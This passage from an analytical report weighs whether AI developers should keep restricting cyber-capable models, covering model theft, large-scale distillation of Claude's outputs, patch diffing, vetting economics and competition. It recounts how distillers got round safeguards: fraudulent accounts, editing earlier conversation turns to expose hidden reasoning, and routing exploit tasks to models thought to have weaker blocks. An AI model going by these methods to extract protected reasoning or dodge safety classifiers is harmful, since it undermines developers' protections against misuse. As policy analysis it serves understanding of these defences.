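Selling to more vetted customers adds little to this risk as long as they all send requests to a model that the developer hosts. The risk grows when the developer puts copies elsewhere, such as on a government's classified network or with another cloud provider, because each copy has its own administrators and defences. The model file is huge, so a developer may notice someone moving it. If it notices too late, it can't withdraw the stolen copy and can only warn defenders to expect attacks.

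### Copying abilities through distillation

Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three Chinese AI companies, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on its answers. Its September report covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
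|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Euronext reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to two senators, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, compared with 1.6 million a day in the later count. Either Alibaba increased its daily use, or Anthropic found accounts it had missed.

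All of these campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic hasn't seen an attempt to distil Mythos. But distillers may not need Mythos. Anthropic's research found that a model can gain dangerous cyber or biology abilities from distillation even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because reasoning skill carries over from one subject to another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises the same concern about training on ordinary coding help. So even if a classifier blocks all exploit writing, distillers can still copy some of the underlying ability.

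Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu worked directly on hacking skill. It turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards spoiled the results and Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu then collected solutions from another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to grade them, because its staff thought both had weaker safeguards. Fable's strict safeguards worked, but Zhipu could still get useful training data from a competitor's model and an older Anthropic model.

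Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Nobody outside Zhipu can tell how much of that skill came from distillation rather than the company's own work.

#### How well the countermeasures work

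The most valuable material for training a copy of a model is the reasoning it writes before an answer, and most of the new defences protect this reasoning. Anthropic now shows users a summary of the reasoning. With Fable 5.1, it also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get the model to reveal its reasoning. The restriction covers all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*.

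Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that such measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that on some days the amount was too small to measure, and that Anthropic sometimes banned accounts within two hours.

In an OpenAI test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier answer 54.0% of the time against GPT‑6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT‑6.2 Astra with updated ones.

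These are large improvements, but each company measured its own defences. Anthropic can count only the data collection it detects, so its figure would also fall if distillers learned to look like ordinary customers. OpenAI's test covers hidden reasoning, but distillers can still learn from visible answers. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic expects the contest with distillers to continue and says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

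The new classifier seems to do little harm to honest customers. Anthropic puts its false blocks at under 0.1%, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports, though some developers had to change their software. The company also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Even at Fable's prices, a trillion tokens would bring in only $8 million if they were all input and $40 million if they were all output, and most distillers were using the cheaper Opus. By comparison, Anthropic took in about $17 billion last quarter. We exclude this lost revenue from our cost of restriction, which counts only lawful customers.

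#### Evidence from outside the companies

The best outside support for these claims is a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI in the US, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

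The agencies may have relied partly on what American AI companies told them. They seem to have had information beyond Anthropic's reports, because the six include StepFun, which Anthropic didn't name in February or September. China has rejected such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

#### Could someone distil Mythos through an approved account?

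An approved customer could try to collect Mythos's answers to train another model, but large-scale collection should stand out, because a twelve-person testing firm has no reason to send tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts. A smaller collection might go unnoticed and still be useful, since Anthropic found that distillation can improve a model considerably with fewer exchanges than these companies gathered.

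Capabilities may leak without the customer knowing. SenseTime, another of the seven Chinese companies, trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors. Other businesses had recorded the conversations while passing users' requests to the model. Tom's Hardware points out that this is hard to stop because the original accounts can be legitimate. If an approved security firm used Mythos through an outside coding tool, its conversations could be recorded and sold in the same way. Anthropic could close the account afterwards, but the buyer would keep the data and any model trained on it.

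### When a patch reveals the flaw

Defenders can also help attackers by fixing software. A patch changes some of the program's code, and an attacker who compares the old and new versions can see where to look for the flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then running software with a flaw that has become much easier to find. This is one reason to restrict help even with flaws that are already public, such as the one in OpenAI's React example.

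AI makes it much cheaper to write exploits for such flaws. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Zhipu's model, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined them into an exploit for one type of computer system. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. This was one test in an isolated environment, and it didn't measure how quickly criminals exploit a typical patch. But Anthropic also lists racing to exploit newly patched flaws among opportunistic attackers' methods.

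An attacker can benefit from Mythos without using it if a Glasswing partner uses Mythos to find a flaw and the attacker works out an exploit from the patch. Suppose the software maker publishes the patch on a Monday and the attacker has an exploit by Tuesday. An office whose browser updates overnight is hardly exposed, but a hospital that spends 30 days testing the patch before installing it on medical equipment is exposed for 29 days.

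The partner may still have been right to find and fix the flaw, depending on how soon someone else would have found it. The hospital is better off with a patch now if criminals would have found the flaw next month, but it might have been safer without the discovery if nobody else would have found it for ten years. As attackers' models improve, they become more likely to find such flaws soon, so the argument for finding and fixing them first gets stronger.

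The AI developer is unlikely to notice this kind of leak, because the attacker can do all the work with another company's model. The software maker may learn about it from victims. It can delay publishing technical details until most customers have updated, which slows attackers down, but it can't withdraw the patch without leaving everyone unprotected.

Unfixed flaws are even more valuable. Each Glasswing partner holds a list of those it has found. A thief who stole a list would gain part of what Mythos can do without needing access to the model, and closing the partner's account wouldn't stop the thief from using it. Partners can reduce this risk by fixing flaws quickly and limiting who can read the list.

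### How the risk grows with sales

Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a leak, because someone steals their login or because they misuse it themselves. This rate is invented, since nobody has published a real one. If users leak independently, the chance of at least one leak among n users is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 500 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 39%. With 200 organisations of 75 users each, or 15,000 users in total, the developer should expect about 15 leaks a year, and the chance of having none is less than one in a million.

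Now suppose those 200 organisations provide the 24 that approved customers paid in our earlier example, where the developer's total revenue without restrictions was 1,000. The 20 biggest spenders account for half of it. If the developer approves the biggest spenders first, it gets these results:

| Organisations approved | Users | Revenue recovered | Leaks expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,500 | 12 | 1.5 |
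| 100 | 7,500 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 24 | 15 |

Going from 20 organisations to 200 doubles the revenue but multiplies the expected leaks by ten. The last 100 organisations bring in 4 in revenue and add 7.5 expected leaks. If an average leak costs the developer 0.2, the added leaks cost 1.5, so approving these organisations is worthwhile. If it costs 1, the developer makes a net loss of 3.5 by approving them and has a financial reason to leave them out.

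Leaks may also come in groups. Suppose that each organisation, rather than each user, has a 0.1% chance of a break-in each year, and that a break-in exposes all 75 of its accounts. Across 200 organisations, the average is still 15 exposed accounts a year, but the chance of any break-in in a given year is only 18%. A developer could therefore go several years without a leak and wrongly conclude that its programme was safe.

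Cutting the user cap from 75 to 25 reduces the number of users to 5,000 and the expected number of leaks to about five. Revenue may fall much less, because 25 testers can do a lot of the work that 75 did, and software agents can do some of the rest. But if the cap is too tight, colleagues may share logins, which makes misuse harder to trace.

Replacing keys often limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. The key in the ShinyHunters case worked for about three weeks. Fifteen such thefts a year would give criminals about 315 days of use. If customers replace their keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, so the total falls to about 53 days. Replacing keys doesn't help if the thief is still inside the customer's network and can copy each new one.

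Monitoring can shorten the time further. If it caught every theft within a day, criminals would have at most 15 days of use a year. For customers whose data the developer doesn't store, such monitoring would depend on an arrangement like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

An attack can succeed in less than a day. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that caught them the next morning would be too late for that victim, though it could protect their later targets.

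## Whether the restriction outlasts competition

Outsiders can get a restricted capability even if nobody steals a model or misuses an account, because a competitor may build an equally capable model. If the competitor sells it with fewer blocks, frustrated customers and rejected attackers can use that model instead. This shift raises M and lowers L in the earlier condition for lasting restraint.

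A competing model can attract many more legitimate customers than attackers, or the reverse. A rival that vets customers just as carefully but decides faster will attract many testers and few attackers. A free model that is good at hacking and mediocre at everything else will attract attackers, but a bank won't move its office work to it. The effect of competition therefore depends on who catches up and how they release their model, as well as how soon.

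### How long a lead lasts

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" in a draft blog post accidentally made public in March. The company announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Measured by release dates, its lead over its closest rival lasted about two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT‑5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI, tested both models. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview and slightly better on some measures, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*.

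The two companies' models still performed similarly in June. On CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, OpenAI's updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber scored 85.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

By November it was hard to tell which lab was ahead. Anthropic's table gives CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT‑6 Cyber, but Anthropic notes that each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the gap may reflect the tasks instead of the models. The table has no cyber score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On the coding test FrontierSWE v2, Carbon scored 61.2%, compared with 65.5% for GPT‑6 Astra and 69.9% for Fable 5.2. Coding skill helps with hacking, so Google is probably not far behind in hacking, but this is only a guess.

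Open-weight models matter more for safety, because nobody can vet their users. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, Zhipu's GLM‑5.2 from June did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4‑Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

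AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network. The 32-step attack would have taken a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM‑5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek's model did worse. Overall, AISI put the open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show what either kind of model could do against a well-guarded bank. The closed models that GLM‑5.2 and V4‑Pro matched also came out before Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps.

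Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July, and a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM‑5.2 but failed the hardest levels of a test built from 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs website code. Its safeguards didn't block exploit development.

Zhipu's GLM‑5.3 came much closer, writing nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. On that measure, an open-weight model nearly caught up in less than eight months. But this was one test, and Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese models, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

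These results partly test Anthropic's June forecast, which implied that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI already had one by AISI's measure, and Zhipu has come close by Anthropic's measure. Two companies aren't "many", but the forecast looks about right or slightly too slow.

Measuring the lead in months also leaves out price. AISI paid about $85 for one long attack run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro. An attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times. They could try a different victim each time and look for easy ones, though repetition doesn't help with a step that the model can't do at all.

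Meanwhile, the closed models keep improving. Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% on Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, and Mythos 5.2, released about ten weeks later, scored 89.6%. A developer can therefore keep restricting its newest model for years, even though each skill stays exclusive for only a few months.

All these comparisons concern cybersecurity. AISI says its results don't apply to other capabilities, so the lead in biology could be much longer or shorter.

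### OpenAI criticised the narrow release, then narrowed its own

OpenAI attacked Anthropic's invitation-only approach almost immediately. When it announced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber on 14 April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Later that month OpenAI's Sasha Baker told Gold that OpenAI had to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only "the Fortune 50". Anthropic answered that a more gradual, cautious approach would slow an arms race with hackers who use AI.

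On 30 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT‑5.5‑Cyber would go first "to critical cyber defenders". Applicants had to describe their credentials and how they planned to use the model. TechCrunch, which reported the announcement, noted that OpenAI had earlier criticized Anthropic for limiting access to Mythos.

The reversal was smaller than the headline suggests. OpenAI had already limited the initial release of GPT‑5.4‑Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and had promised to widen access over time. On 16 April, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". OpenAI and Anthropic therefore both kept their most permissive model for a small group. However, OpenAI also wanted to give thousands of ordinary defenders a somewhat looser general model,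 while Anthropic was offering Mythos only to its partners. OpenAI's public criticism was still unfair, since it was also deciding who got the best tools.

Companies have commercial reasons to copy a rival's restriction. If OpenAI had sold GPT‑5.5‑Cyber without vetting customers, it would have won some of Anthropic's frustrated customers but taken most of the blame for the first serious attack. Because both companies restrict access, neither loses many customers to the other. Axios pointed out in June that selective access also let both companies make money from dangerous capabilities while they considered going public.

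The companies compete to serve more vetted customers. On 22 June, while export controls barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, OpenAI released its updated GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and announced wider partnerships in countries including Australia, France, Japan and South Korea. It also began letting approved security vendors build GPT‑5.5 with looser safeguards into their products, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In November OpenAI backed a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with small budgets, according to IBTimes Australia.

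Some customers use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks received Mythos Preview in April and were also among the early users of GPT‑6 Cyber. If Claude refuses a request from one of their testers, the tester can try OpenAI's model instead. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a strong reason to stop blocking vetted customers, but less reason to unblock the public, who would get a similar refusal from the other company.

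### From 50 invited organisations to individual subscribers

In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos, all by invitation. Since October, individual researchers on ordinary paid plans have been able to apply. Either Anthropic widened access because its safeguards had improved, as it had planned, or sales pressure led it to accept more risk.

Anthropic announced most of this in advance. In April it said a wider release would depend on better safeguards. In early June it said it would expand the Cyber Verification Program to give Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic repeated in August that members of that programme would get Mythos access later. Individual subscribers also get much less than Glasswing partners, because the safeguards for Defense Access still interrupt most cyber operations.

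On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. But it released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic can hardly have solved the problem in that time. The 2 June post asked for safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's blocks were strong but broad, so Anthropic more likely dropped the requirement for precision. That may have been safe, but it also let Anthropic start selling the model sooner.

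Anthropic was clearly under sales pressure by the time it wrote the October rules. Axios reports that by early June, organisations had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. It widened access six days after the quarter ended and 20 days before it filed its public prospectus. The timing is suspicious, but the move also fits the plan Anthropic had announced months earlier.

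One researcher's experience also fits both explanations. The researcher, who writes AppSec Santa, a one-person security newsletter, asked Claude Code in May to explain a worm that steals logins for AI coding tools. Claude refused. The researcher applied to the verification programme at noon, citing published work on the worm, and had approval by 3:27 pm. The same question then got a detailed answer. The approval covered Anthropic's Opus models, not Mythos. The speed may reflect an efficient process, since a reviewer can check a well-documented applicant quickly, or it may reflect a thin check, and an honest applicant would pass in either case.

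#### Evidence that would settle it

Anthropic doesn't seem to publish rejection rates. They would help, but the raw figures could mislead. If Anthropic rejected 30% of applicants in October and 10% the following March, it may have lowered its standards, or weak applicants may have stopped applying. An auditor could sample applications from both months, remove the dates and have the same reviewers judge them all. If the reviewers rejected 30% of the March sample, their standard would be stricter than the one Anthropic used that month.

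Anthropic could also repeat its tier test. It would have to use the same model and challenges each time, so that only the safeguards changed, and run many more trials. With 50 trials, a drop in Defense Access blocks from 46 to 40 could easily be due to chance.

In OpenAI's August test of advanced attack requests, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%. The previous restricted model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, completed only 57.3%, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. The top tier therefore became far more permissive in about three months. Much more now depends on OpenAI's vetting, though the results don't show that the vetting got worse.

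Rules that a developer sets before it knows the demand are harder to relax later. If Anthropic drops one of its published requirements for Red Team Access while applicants are waiting, we should suspect sales pressure. So far the company has announced stricter login rules for Defense Access, starting 15 December.

Anthropic introduced automatic cyber blocks on its public model Opus 4.7 in April. In October, the safeguards on the public version of the more capable Opus 5.5 still stopped every attempted cyber operation in Anthropic's test, Help Net Security reports. Blocks on public models affect far more customers than the verification rules do, so a company giving in to sales pressure would have good reason to loosen them first. Anthropic has reduced false blocks since then, but it still blocks exploit writing. On this evidence, planned release is the better explanation for the widening,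 although sales pressure may well have affected its pace.

### Promises, investors and founders

A developer could make its restriction last longer by promising to keep it, but Anthropic's recent promises depend on what its rivals do. Under its February 2026 policy, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over competitors, it no longer promises to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate. On AISI's cyber tests, its lead over OpenAI lasted about two weeks, so this exception could apply most of the time.

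Anthropic's prospectus takes a similar position on slowing down. According to thezvi, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The company also tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

Going public adds financial pressure, and Anthropic's contracts for computing power could make it worse. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. We assumed earlier that a lost sale saves the developer the cost of running the model. But if the developer has already paid for the computers and nobody else needs them, it saves almost nothing. Anthropic was short of capacity in 2026, so it could use the computers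 for other customers. If growth slows, though, investors may see each blocked request as a lost sale that would have cost almost nothing to make.

Anthropic can resist this pressure for a long time if its leaders want to. It had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale. The founders also control most of the votes, so outside investors can't force them to loosen the blocks.

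Neither founder control nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust obliges Anthropic to keep a restriction that its founders no longer want. Founder control protects whatever the founders decide, including a decision to release more. The Trust elects a majority of the board, but thezvi explains that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

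Anthropic's promise would be more useful if it specified in advance when a block will end. For example, Anthropic could say that it will stop blocking a skill once an open-weight model reaches a certain score on a named test. Outsiders could then tell whether it had lifted the block because the dangerous skill was already freely available or because it wanted the sales.

### Three competitive situations

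We apply the condition N + M < L to different kinds of competition, using the invented developer from the earlier example. Its net cost of restraint is 52, and it avoids an expected loss of 60. All figures here are invented.

| Situation | Net cost N | Customers who leave, M | Total cost | Avoided loss L | Worth restricting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole leader | 52 | 0 | 52 | 60 | Yes |
| Two leaders, both restricting | 52 | 5 | 57 | 58 | Barely |
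| Equal open-weight model, unrestricted | 39 | 10 | 49 | 25 | No |

A sole leader doesn't lose any customer completely, because customers have no better alternative. In that case, keeping the restriction beats lifting it by a margin of 8. Anthropic was briefly the sole leader in April.

When two leaders both restrict, customers move between them over small differences, such as how quickly each approves applicants. Some attackers rejected by one company are approved by the other, so the avoided loss falls slightly. Suppose one company cuts its reviews from two weeks to two days and takes another 5 in revenue from its rival. The rival's total cost rises to 62, above 58, so it speeds up its reviews too. The customers even out again, but both companies now check applicants less carefully. They could keep strict blocks for the public for years while their vetting steadily weakens. A minimum vetting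 standard that applied to both would prevent this.

An open-weight model that matches the restricted capability makes the restriction both cheaper and less useful. Suppose half of the lawful demand for that capability goes to the free model whatever the developer does, which cuts D from 60 to 30. If revenue from constrained products also halves, to 5, the developer recovers 12 + 5 = 17, and the net cost is 30 + 20 − 17 + 6 = 39. Few customers leave completely, because the free model is worse at other work. But an attacker whom the developer turns away can use the free model instead. With the restriction, the developer still mostly avoids lawsuits and bad publicity over attacks that used its own product, a benefit we have put at 25. That is less than the net cost, so the restriction is no longer worth keeping for the developer, and it gives the public little protection.

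At the end of 2026, the newest cyber skills are in the second situation, since both leading sellers restrict them. Skills at the level of Mythos Preview are approaching the third, if Anthropic's result for GLM‑5.3 is correct. The calculation suggests lifting the blocks on those older skills once the result is confirmed, and keeping the blocks on skills that open-weight models don't yet have.

A classifier on the newest model can't easily allow only what Mythos Preview could have managed, because a request for an exploit may look much the same whether the flaw is easy or extremely hard to exploit. A developer could instead remove the cyber blocks from an older model whose capabilities attackers can already get for free, and keep the blocks on the new one.
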